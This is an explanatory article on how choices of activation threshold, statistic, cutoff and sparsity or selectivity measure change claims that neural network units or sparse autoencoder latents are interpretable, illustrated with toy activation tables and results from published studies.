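# How the choice of statistic and cutoff shapes claims that a neural network is interpretable

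## How a claim of interpretability is built from activations

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained neural network. A network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. The weights that connect these layers are set by training rather than by hand, so nobody knows in advance what a given part of the network responds to. To find out, researchers run the network on many inputs and record the numbers inside it, called activations. Many papers then score each unit and count the units that score well to support a claim such as "most units are interpretable".

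A claim of interpretability starts from a table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any function that gives one number per input as a unit. The simplest is a single neuron. In image networks, the unit is usually a convolutional channel, which applies one small filter at every position and so produces a map of numbers for each image. Researchers either collapse the map to one number or give every position its own row. For language models, the rows are usually tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads.

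### Why researchers moved from neurons to latents

A single neuron's activations can be hard to interpret because the neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight combines 25 possible links. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

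One suspected cause is superposition. A network may represent more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons, which works as long as few features occur at once. If so, the better columns are those directions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to look for them. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, an activation vector $x$ goes through two steps:

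$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

The rows of $M$ are the dictionary directions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $c$ is the activation of one latent, which is a unit of the SAE. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most latents to zero. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents this way in the dictionary they studied most closely.

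It is hard to check whether the latents are the right columns. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, points out that nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers rely on proxy scores unless they use artificial data in which they planted the features.

### Five units, ten inputs

Suppose a researcher runs ten short texts through a small language model and records five units. Each text carries one label.

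| Text | Label | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | French | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | French | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | code | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | code | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | recipe | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | recipe | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | news | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | news | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

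Each column shows a unit's lifetime sparsity, or how few inputs activate it. B is active on one text in ten, and A on seven. Each row shows an input's population sparsity, or how few units it activates. Text 1 activates one unit, and text 7 activates two. Neuroscientists use the same two terms, and *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies one formula to both, summing over stimuli for lifetime sparsity and over neurons for population sparsity.

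Unlike those two quantities, selectivity depends on the labels. It is how much more a unit responds to one category than to all others. Unit A averages 7.7 on French and 0.6 on everything else, so it is highly selective.

Three more measures require a decision about when a unit is "on". If any activation above zero counts, A is active on seven texts, three of them French. Its precision for French, the share of its active inputs that contain the concept, is 3/7, or 0.43. Its recall, the share of French inputs that activate it, is 3/3, or 1. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs where unit and concept are both present by the number where at least one is, which again gives 3/7. B's precision for code is 1, but it misses two of the three code texts, so its recall and IoU are both 0.33.

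Papers differ in which number they call precision and which they call recall, so readers have to check. The definitions above treat the unit as a detector of the concept. If the explanation is instead treated as a predictor of the unit's activity, the two names swap. Oikarinen and colleagues use this predictor convention and call the choice arbitrary. In their example, a unit that responds to pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" fits the three pictures that activate the unit, but also the three that don't. Precision is therefore 1 and recall 0.5 with the unit as detector, and the reverse in their paper. IoU is 0.5 under both conventions.

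### Six choices between the table and the headline

The choice of inputs and their labels limits every later step. Unit E never fires and looks dead, but it may be a unit for Korean text, which the table doesn't include. Unit D fires on one French text, one code text and one news text, so its best precision is 1/3. Without the two news texts, this would be 1/2.

The choice of inputs also determines the available labels, which limit the concepts a unit can match. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the channels of image networks with a data set in which people had marked concepts pixel by pixel. They warn that a unit tuned to an unlabelled concept will score badly, and their check with human raters supports this. Among the units that people could interpret in one network, raters accepted the method's label for 71% in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in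 the first, where the data set had too few colours and textures to match the units.

The researcher next chooses an activation threshold, above which a unit counts as active. If the threshold is half of a unit's own maximum, A's faint responses to code and recipes no longer count, and its precision rises from 0.43 to 1. Precision also rises with the threshold in real latents. Bricken and colleagues examined one that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic accounts for 81% of all tokens on which the latent is active, 25% of those on which it is barely active, and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. Bau and colleagues set a high threshold, counting only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations.

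Then the researcher picks a statistic. Oikarinen and colleagues collected 18 different statistics from 19 studies and found that papers often gave no reason for their choice. A reason would help because the choice can change the result. B, for example, has perfect precision but a poor IoU.

The cutoff is the score above which a unit counts as interpretable. Bau and colleagues put it at an IoU of 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this is surprisingly low and that nobody explained it. Bau and colleagues did report that other cutoffs leave the ranking of networks stable. That is a fair defence of a comparison between networks, but it does nothing for a statement about what share of units is interpretable, because the share moves with the cutoff. (The number does not carry over to the toy table, where any overlap at all gives an IoU of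 at least 0.1 and even D would pass.)

A single study can contain two cutoffs. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines latents from a model that predicts protein structure. A judge sees four genuine examples for a latent plus one intruder and has to find the intruder, with a 20% chance of guessing right. The paper calls a latent interpretable if the judge's accuracy is at least 0.5. Its released code also flags latents that beat chance at p < 0.05, a weaker cutoff that 61 of 141 latents meet. At the median of 42 trials, the flag requires 14 correct answers and the paper's cutoff requires 21.

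The percentage of units called interpretable also depends on which units are counted. Bricken and colleagues left out 168 latents that never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, together 11% of the dictionary. The Boltz-1 study drew its latents from between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, after an earlier design had sampled a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. The paper reports this change, but a percentage from the later sample describes only latents in the 20th-to-60th percentile range.

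The last step is to combine the scores into one number. Cunningham and colleagues averaged over 150 units per method. They also listed the first five latents of one dictionary, with scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The mean of these five scores is 0.31, and 40% of them are above 0.5. Both summaries are correct, but they give rather different impressions. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts that had at least one matching unit, so ten units that detect dogs add no more to the count than one does. Bricken and colleagues reported median scores from a human rater of 0 for neurons and 12 for latents, on a scale where they found values above 8 "quite interpretable". The 12 is the median over slices of a latent's activation range, not over whole latents.

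### From 20% to 75% on the same table

Two researchers score the toy table using all ten texts. Both assign each unit its best-matching concept and report the share of units whose score reaches a cutoff of 0.5. The first researcher counts any activation above zero, scores by IoU and includes all five units. The second counts only activations of at least half the unit's maximum, scores by precision and leaves out unit E. In the results table, only one choice changes at a time.

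| Activation threshold | Statistic | Units counted | Units that pass | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above zero | IoU | all five | C | 20% |
| half of maximum | IoU | all five | A, C | 40% |
| half of maximum | precision | all five | A, B, C | 60% |
| half of maximum | precision | the four that fire | A, B, C | 75% |

So "one unit in five is interpretable" and "most units are interpretable" describe the same fifty numbers.

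One researcher can argue that later layers receive faint activations as well as strong ones, that a unit that misses most of its concept is a poor detector, and that dead units are part of the network or dictionary. The other can cite Bricken and colleagues, who argue that strong activations affect the output more, and that precision (they say specificity) matters more than recall for ruling out polysemanticity. The disagreement is partly about what the units will be used for. Someone who wants to monitor a model for code cannot rely on B, which misses two in three code texts. Someone who only asks whether B mixes unrelated concepts may be satisfied, though a perfect score from a single active text is weak evidence. If the 75% researcher had happened to collect no news, D would also have reached 0.5 and the headline would have been 100%.

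### Sparse, matched to concepts, understood

Papers tend to conflate three claims: that a network's activity is sparse, that its units match human concepts, and that someone understands its computation. Even a percentage that holds up under every change of statistic or cutoff supports only one of them.

Sparse activity does not make a unit monosemantic. C and D are each active on three of ten texts, but only C's activity tracks a topic, recipes. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the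 neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the neuron that mixes two meanings.

The number of units that match concepts can change with little or no effect on what the network can do. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 channels, making each new unit a blend of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The rotation lost no information, and a following layer that undoes it computes exactly what it did before. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training that penalises selectivity for image classes. In one network, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on test accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. A network can evidently perform well with few selective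 units, so the number of them is weak evidence about how it works.

Understanding the computation takes a different kind of evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish evidence that two things occur together, evidence that changing one changes the other, and evidence of what would have happened on a particular input had something inside the model been different. An explanation that predicts when a latent fires is evidence that the latent and what the explanation describes occur together, but not that the model uses the latent for anything. Precision, recall, IoU and selectivity also provide evidence only of co-occurrence.

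Some studies gather further evidence about individual units. Bricken and colleagues switched off the Arabic latent and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, which is evidence that the latent has a causal role. For the layer as a whole, they replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction and kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. They advise treating that figure with considerable caution and say they cannot yet tell how far the latents are the "full story" of the layer. The figure measures how much of the layer's contribution the SAE preserves, which can include computation that nobody has followed. For units that detect curves in images, Olah and colleagues assembled seven lines of evidence, including tests with synthetic curves at controlled angles, a reading of the detection algorithm from the weights, and a version of the detectors with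 every weight set by hand, which closely mimicked the originals.

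## Choosing a measure of sparsity

Sparsity is the easiest of the three claims to support. Measuring it takes only a list of numbers and a formula for how concentrated they are, with no labels or account of what a unit responds to. The list is a column of the activation table for lifetime sparsity and a row for population sparsity. But several formulas are in common use, and they can rank the same two lists in opposite orders.

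### The formulas

The list has entries $c_1, \dots, c_N$, which we assume are nonnegative. If some are negative, most of these measures use absolute values. $L_1$ is the sum of the entries, $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, $\bar c$ is the mean, and $c_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest entry.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Sparser means |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of entries with $c_j \neq 0$ | 0 to $N$ | lower |
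| L0 with tolerance $\epsilon$ | number of entries with $c_j > \epsilon$ | 0 to $N$ | lower |
| Hoyer | $\dfrac{\sqrt N - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt N - 1}$ | 0 to 1 | higher |
| Treves–Rolls | $\dfrac{(L_1/L_2)^2}{N}$ | $1/N$ to 1 | lower |
| Gini index | $1 - 2\sum_k \dfrac{c_{(k)}}{L_1}\cdot\dfrac{N-k+\frac12}{N}$ | 0 to $1-1/N$ | higher |
| Kurtosis | $\dfrac{\frac1N\sum_j (c_j-\bar c)^4}{\left(\frac1N\sum_j (c_j-\bar c)^2\right)^2}$ | 1 to $N-2+\frac{1}{N-1}$ | higher |
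| Entropy | $-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$, with $p_j=c_j/L_1$ | 0 to $\log_2 N$ | lower |

L0 counts nonzero values, so a value of 0.0001 adds as much to it as a value of 100. Treating values below a tolerance as zero removes that problem, but the result then depends on the tolerance the researcher chooses.

The Hoyer and Treves–Rolls measures both rescale the ratio $L_1/L_2$, which runs from 1 when a single entry is non-zero to $\sqrt N$ when all entries are equal. For lists of the same length, they always give the same sparsity ranking. The square of the ratio can be read as the effective number of active entries, because a list with $k$ equal non-zero entries gives exactly $k$.

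Economists devised the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth. The index is twice the area between the diagonal and a curve that plots the cumulative share of the total against the fraction of entries counted, starting from the smallest. A list of $N$ entries scores $1-k/N$ if $k$ of them are equal and non-zero and the rest are zero.

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and many papers subtract that 3 and report "excess kurtosis", so readers have to check which number a paper reports. Kurtosis is the only measure in the table that subtracts the mean first. As a result, a list of nine 0s and one 1 has the same kurtosis as a list of nine 1s and one 0. Kurtosis alone therefore cannot distinguish a unit that fires on a tenth of inputs from one that is silent on a tenth of them.

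Entropy measures how evenly the total is spread. Some researchers square the entries before normalising them, which looks like a technicality and isn't.

Of these measures, only L0 is defined for a list of zeros, because the others would divide by zero. A dead unit, such as E in the toy table, therefore drops out of the average unless the researcher assigns it a value.

### Two lists, opposite answers

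List A is one 10 and nine 1s. List B is three 3s and seven 0s. (They have nothing to do with units A and B in the toy table.)

| Measure | List A | List B | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 10 | 3 | B |
| L0, values below 1.5 count as zero | 1 | 3 | A |
| Hoyer | 0.62 | 0.66 | B |
| Treves–Rolls | 0.33 | 0.30 | B |
| Gini index | 0.43 | 0.70 | B |
| Kurtosis | 8.1 | 1.8 | A |
| Entropy of the values | 2.50 bits | 1.58 bits | B |
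| Entropy of the squared values | 0.67 bits | 1.58 bits | A |

The two L0 rows differ because exact L0 counts the nine 1s in list A as active, while L0 with a tolerance of 1.5 does not. The correct number of active entries is one if the 1s are background noise, and ten if they are latents that each add something to a reconstruction.

The two entropy rows differ because squaring gives large values a bigger share of the total. In list A, the 10 makes up 53% of the sum of the values but 92% of the sum of their squares. In list B, each of the three equal entries makes up a third of either sum, so the entropy stays the same.

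Kurtosis is higher for list A for two reasons. First, subtracting the mean makes the nine 1s a baseline from which the 10 departs. List A's kurtosis of 8.1 is the highest that ten numbers can have, and it would be the same if the 10 were a 2 or a 2,000. Second, raising to the fourth power gives the largest entry enormous weight, which is enough on its own to put list A ahead. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) uses a version without the subtraction, $\sum_j c_j^4/(\sum_j c_j^2)^2$, which gives 0.84 for list A and 0.33 for list B.

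Converting the scores into effective numbers of active entries puts them on one scale. List B has three by every formula. List A has 10 by L0, 5.7 by entropy, 3.3 by $L_1/L_2$, 1.6 by entropy of the squares and 1.2 by uncentred kurtosis. Uncentred kurtosis belongs in this series because it is a squared $L_2/L_1$ ratio computed on squared values, as Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring*. The more weight a formula gives to large entries, the fewer active entries list A appears to have. Its number falls below three by entropy of the squares and by kurtosis, so list A is sparser than list B by those two measures and less sparse by the other three.

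Changing the 10 in list A to a 12 is enough to make list A sparser than list B by the Hoyer measure, 0.68 to 0.66. By Gini, list B would still be much sparser, 0.70 to 0.47, and the 10 would have to grow past 36 before list A became the sparser one.

### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

One way to choose a sparsity measure is to decide in advance how it should behave. Hurley and Rickard tested 15 measures against six criteria, four of which come from the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on inequality.

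| Criterion | Change to the list | Sparsity should |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | move part of a larger entry to a smaller one, leaving the larger one still ahead | fall |
| Scaling | multiply every entry by the same positive number | stay the same |
| Rising tide | add the same positive number to every entry (unless all are equal) | fall |
| Cloning | join the list to a copy of itself | stay the same |
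| Bill Gates | keep increasing one entry that is already large enough | rise |
| Babies | add an entry of zero | rise |

These are their findings for the measures relevant here. Their L0 counts zeros instead of non-zeros, so a higher number means a sparser list.

| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
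| L0 with tolerance | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| $L_1$ | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| $L_2/L_1$ | yes | yes | no* | no | yes | no |
| Hoyer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Kurtosis, uncentred | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Entropy of squared values | no | no* | no | no | no | no |
| Gini index | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Small examples show most of the failures. A Robin Hood transfer, which moves value from a larger entry to a smaller one, should lower measured sparsity. Changing [0, 1, 3, 5] to [0, 2, 3, 4] is such a transfer, but L0 stays the same. Changing [0.3, 1, 2] to [0.31, 0.99, 2] is another, but uncentred kurtosis rises from 0.656 to 0.659. The ordinary centred kurtosis also fails rising tide, which requires sparsity to fall when the same positive constant is added to every entry, because subtracting the mean cancels the constant.

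The two starred entries look like mistakes. For lists of equal length, Hoyer rises whenever $L_2/L_1$ does, so the two measures must get the same result on rising tide, and both pass. For example, adding 0.5 to each entry of [1, 3, 5] lowers $L_2/L_1$ from 0.657 to 0.637. The entropy formula that Hurley and Rickard print normalises the values first, so doubling every entry cannot change the result, and entropy must pass scaling. Its value also falls as a list gets sparser, contrary to their convention, so the rest of the entropy row deserves little weight.

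With the sign reversed and $\log N$ added, entropy does very well. Cao and colleagues, who monitor worn bearings through their vibrations, found that this "negative entropy" meets Robin Hood, scaling, rising tide and cloning. Their text adds Bill Gates to the list, and their table adds babies instead. Two theorems by Hurley and Rickard settle the matter: a measure that meets Robin Hood and scaling also meets Bill Gates, and one that meets cloning as well also meets babies. So negative entropy meets all six. (Weighted by the time an animal spends in each place, it is the spatial information score that neuroscientists use for place cells.)

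The Gini index is therefore not the only measure with a perfect record, though the 2008 paper says so and others repeat it. In the journal version, Hurley and Rickard (2009) found that a second measure, the pq-mean, also meets all six. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, proved the same for a rescaled version that they call the PQ Index:

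$$I_{p,q} = 1 - N^{\frac1q-\frac1p}\,\frac{L_p}{L_q}, \qquad 0<p\le 1<q$$

Here $L_p$ is the $p$-th root of the sum of the entries' $p$-th powers. With $p=1$ and $q=2$, the PQ Index is $1-(L_1/L_2)/\sqrt N$, which uses the same ratio as Hoyer but fixes its one failure. Joining list B to a copy of itself lowers its Hoyer score from 0.66 to 0.58, below the 0.62 of a single copy of list A, but leaves its PQ Index at 0.45. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues, 2016) builds a family of measures that meet the criteria, with the Gini index as its simplest member.

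The six criteria rule out some measures, but those that remain can still rank the same lists differently. The PQ Index and Gini both meet all six, yet if the 10 in list A is raised to 12, list A is sparser by the PQ Index (0.46 to 0.45) and list B is sparser by Gini.

### Do rules for wealth suit activations?

The scaling criterion makes sense for comparing neurons that use ReLU, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. It makes less sense where absolute size matters. Maronidis and colleagues discuss a list of five entries that all equal $10^{-10}$ and conclude that it is totally non-sparse. That is right if the entries are five people's wealth, since the wealth is evenly distributed, but if they are the activations of five latents, a researcher would normally say that none of the latents is active.

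Rising tide assumes that zero means "off", which holds for a latent that goes through a ReLU. Coordinates that can be positive or negative have no such natural zero, and the next layer can absorb an added constant into its bias. Centred kurtosis does not change when a constant is added, which may even be an advantage for these coordinates.

It is hard to justify dropping the cloning criterion for lifetime sparsity, since showing a network the same data set twice shouldn't change a unit's score. But Hurley and Rickard call the criterion arguable for some applications, and it can mislead for population sparsity. Someone explaining a model's behaviour on one input must read 50 explanations if 50 latents are active, whether the dictionary holds 4,000 latents or 64,000. L0 measures this workload because it counts the active latents, which a measure that satisfies cloning can't do.

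The Babies property, that adding zeros increases sparsity, causes the most trouble in practice. Adding ten dead latents to list B raises its Gini index from 0.70 to 0.85 without changing the computation. A dictionary can therefore look sparser because more of its latents are dead. Researchers who report Gini or Hoyer over a whole dictionary should at least report how many latents never fire.

### L0 as the axis for comparing sparse autoencoders

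L0 is the standard measure of sparsity for SAEs, even though it meets only two of the criteria, because reconstruction error is hard to interpret without it. An SAE that can use more latents per input can nearly always reconstruct the input better, so papers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and compare SAEs at similar L0. Some designs fix L0 by keeping only the $k$ largest activations on each input.

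Hurley and Rickard's main objection to L0 is that it is useless for noisy data, where values are almost never exactly zero. This matters less for SAEs, where ReLU produces true zeros, than for GPT-2's neurons. Those neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output is hardly ever exactly zero, so their exact L0 is close to the number of neurons and doesn't measure how concentrated the activity is. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) instead reports the fraction of activations above zero. It calls this fraction "activation sparsity", even though a lower value means a sparser neuron.

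Even for latents, faint activations can change L0 substantially. In the toy table, L0 averages 1.4 units per text, but only 0.9 if a unit counts as active only at half its maximum or more.

The average also doesn't show how activity is divided among the units. In the toy table, 14 of the 50 cells are non-zero, so the average text activates 28% of the units and the average unit is active on 28% of the texts. These two averages are always equal. Two SAEs can have the same L0 of 50 even if one has a few dozen latents that fire on nearly every token and the other has none, so distinguishing them requires the distribution of activity over units.

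SAEs are often trained to minimise something other than L0, because L0 gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, penalised $L_1$, which meets only one of the six criteria. $L_1$ is the same for ten activations of 1 as for a single activation of 10. It also fails the scaling criterion, so an SAE could shrink its activations and lengthen its dictionary directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the activations any sparser. Researchers commonly prevent this by fixing the length of the directions.

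A lower L0 is not better in itself. At an L0 of zero, the latents reconstruct nothing. Experiments with planted features show that latents can mix features when L0 does not match the number of features present.

The ratio $L_1/L_2$ has also supported claims about how many weights a network can lose, which don't require any unit to be interpretable. Diao and colleagues used the PQ Index to derive a lower bound on the number of weights to keep. With $p=1$, $q=2$ and their recommended setting, this bound equals $(L_1/L_2)^2$, the effective number of active entries. They also report that the index falls, rises and falls again as pruning proceeds, and that the rise marks roughly the point where the network begins to underfit.

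### Kurtosis as a test for privileged axes

Kurtosis has been the main measure in theoretical work on whether the individual axes of a representation are special or any other set of perpendicular directions would do as well. If the axes are arbitrary, scoring single units is no better than scoring random directions.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on the residual stream, the list of numbers to which each transformer layer adds its output. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so you could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same model with different coordinates. In theory, then, no coordinate should be special.

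Kurtosis can test whether the residual stream has privileged axes. Without them, each feature should point in a random direction. The coordinates of a random direction in many dimensions behave like draws from a normal distribution, and sums of normal variables are also normal, so the stream's coordinates on any one token should have a kurtosis of about 3. A higher value implies that some axes are privileged, but a value of 3 does not rule this out, because features whose activations are normally distributed would also give 3.

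In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, the average kurtosis was far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3. To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues removed the dependence on axes from the model's normalisation step, but the heavy tails remained. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, with a kurtosis near 3 in the stream, so the model does not need privileged axes. By elimination, the most likely cause was Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored.

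Later work supports this. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* compares 12-million-parameter models trained on the same stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam and stayed near 0 under ordinary gradient descent with momentum. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect in a task where an optimiser recovers a matrix from measurements. Rotating the axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while reordering the axes or flipping their signs changed it only by rounding error. None of these changes affected gradient descent.

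A high kurtosis in the residual stream is thus good evidence that something distinguishes the axes, but not that the axes mean anything. Even one unusual axis can produce it. Replacing one of 1,280 normally distributed coordinates with a value 20 times the typical size raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) therefore uses excess kurtosis only to measure the size of outliers. It tracks their structure separately, for example by the share of layers in which the same coordinate is the largest outlier.

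A more direct test is whether the axes correspond to anything outside the model. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the residual streams of 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model to the single best-correlated axis of another, measured the correlation on held-out sentences, and repeated this after rotating the axes. They ran the same comparison against brain scans of people reading and linguistic properties such as grammaticality.

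The original axes consistently did slightly better than random rotations. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than either, in all 12 models and for every target. Before training, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". This seems fair, because single units carry somewhat more of the structure than random directions do, but most of it does not lie along them.

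They also used kurtosis, but computed it over the weights of a regression that predicts a linguistic property from all the units. In every model, it was higher with the original axes than with random rotations, meaning that the prediction relied on fewer units. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* instead computes the kurtosis of a single neuron's activations across 100 million tokens. Depending on the paper, "high kurtosis" can therefore mean that a few coordinates dominate on a token, that a prediction relies on a few units, or that a neuron is far from its usual level on a few tokens.

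### A sparse unit need not be interpretable

The universal-neurons paper comes closest to treating sparsity as a sign of meaning. It compares GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and looks for neurons that activate on the same tokens in each. Of 98,304 neurons in one model, 1,253 passed its cutoff. These tended to activate rarely and to have very high kurtosis and positive skew (a long tail on the high side only), as the paper says one would expect of monosemantic neurons. The other neurons usually had a kurtosis of about 3. But the paper also inspects many of the neurons and runs several hundred automated tests to find out what they respond to.

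No agreed value separates sparse activations from ordinary ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports kurtosis of 3.7 and 3.9 for GPT-2 neurons on two data sets, as part of testing whether activations are close to normally distributed.

Sparsity cannot replace those further tests, because no measure in this section depends on *which* inputs activate a unit. Reordering the entries of the list leaves every score unchanged. Suppose list B holds a unit's activations on the ten texts of the toy table. Its three 3s can fall on 120 sets of three texts. Only two of these sets, the French texts and the code texts, match a label exactly, and some of the others are as mixed as unit D's. All 120 arrangements have a Gini index of 0.70, a Hoyer score of 0.66 and a kurtosis of 1.8.

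Counterexamples also occur in real models. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) computes how strongly a neuron's weights promote or suppress each token in the vocabulary and takes the kurtosis of those effects. Some of the results are encouraging. Among neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept, the median kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in one model and at the 95th in another. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore wrote a program that rotates a neuron's weights towards higher kurtosis, hoping to split polysemantic neurons into single concepts.

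The program often converged on glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in training and whose vectors have extreme lengths. A direction that singles out such a token is extremely sparse, but it reflects a quirk of the tokenizer, not a concept. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude known glitch tokens by hand, and they also penalised directions that strayed too far from the neuron's own weights. To test the directions found with both safeguards, they had a language model write texts matching each direction's description and checked whether those texts activated the neuron more than unrelated ones. Between 46% and 71% of the directions passed, compared with 17% to 25% by chance. FastICA, a standard method that also searches for high-kurtosis directions, did no better than chance on a similar evaluation.

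An interpretable unit need not be sparse. "Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" describes a neuron that raises the probability of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the probability of those that don't. Its role can be stated in one sentence, yet it affects most of the vocabulary. If a neuron had one effect on exactly half the vocabulary and a different effect on the other half, the kurtosis of its effects would be 1, the lowest possible value.

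## Measuring how selective a unit is for a known category

Measures of selectivity, unlike measures of sparsity, use image labels to quantify how closely a unit's activity follows a known category. Several such measures exist, and in one layer of one network, the share of units that count as highly selective ranges from two thirds to none, depending on the measure.

### Five measures of selectivity

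One measure is a form of precision, the share of a unit's top images that fit a common theme. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly and highlighted the region responsible in each. Online workers named the common theme and marked the images that didn't fit. If 50 of the 60 show lamps, the unit's precision is 0.83. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 0.75, and those with an object as their theme are the "object detectors" of the title.

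Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared averages instead. Their index, which later work calls class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), is

$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

where $\mu_A$ is the unit's average activation on the class with the highest average and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its average on everything else. It is 0 if all classes have the same average and 1 if the unit is active for one class only. A score of 0.9 means that the average for the top class is 19 times the average elsewhere.

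Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, compared these two measures with stricter ones. A unit is localist for a class if every member of the class activates it more than any non-member does. Recall at perfect precision turns this into a matter of degree: it is the share of the class that activates the unit more than the strongest non-member does. Maximum informedness tries every class and every activation threshold and keeps the highest value of

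$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

where specificity is the share of non-members that stay below the threshold. Informedness is therefore the share of members that activate the unit minus the share of non-members that do.

Here are the scores of four units from the toy table of ten texts. Precision uses the top three texts, since there aren't 60.

| Unit and class | Precision, top 3 | CCMAS | Localist | Recall at perfect precision | Maximum informedness |
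|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, French | 1.00 | 0.86 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, code | undefined | 1.00 | no | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C, recipes | 0.67 | 0.93 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D, news | 0.33 | 0.42 | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B has a perfect CCMAS because it never fires outside code, although it misses two of the three code texts. Its precision is undefined because only one text activates it. C separates recipes from everything else, but its precision can't exceed 0.67 because the table has only two recipes. D scores higher than B on the last two measures because of a single news text, which is a reason to distrust either measure on small samples.

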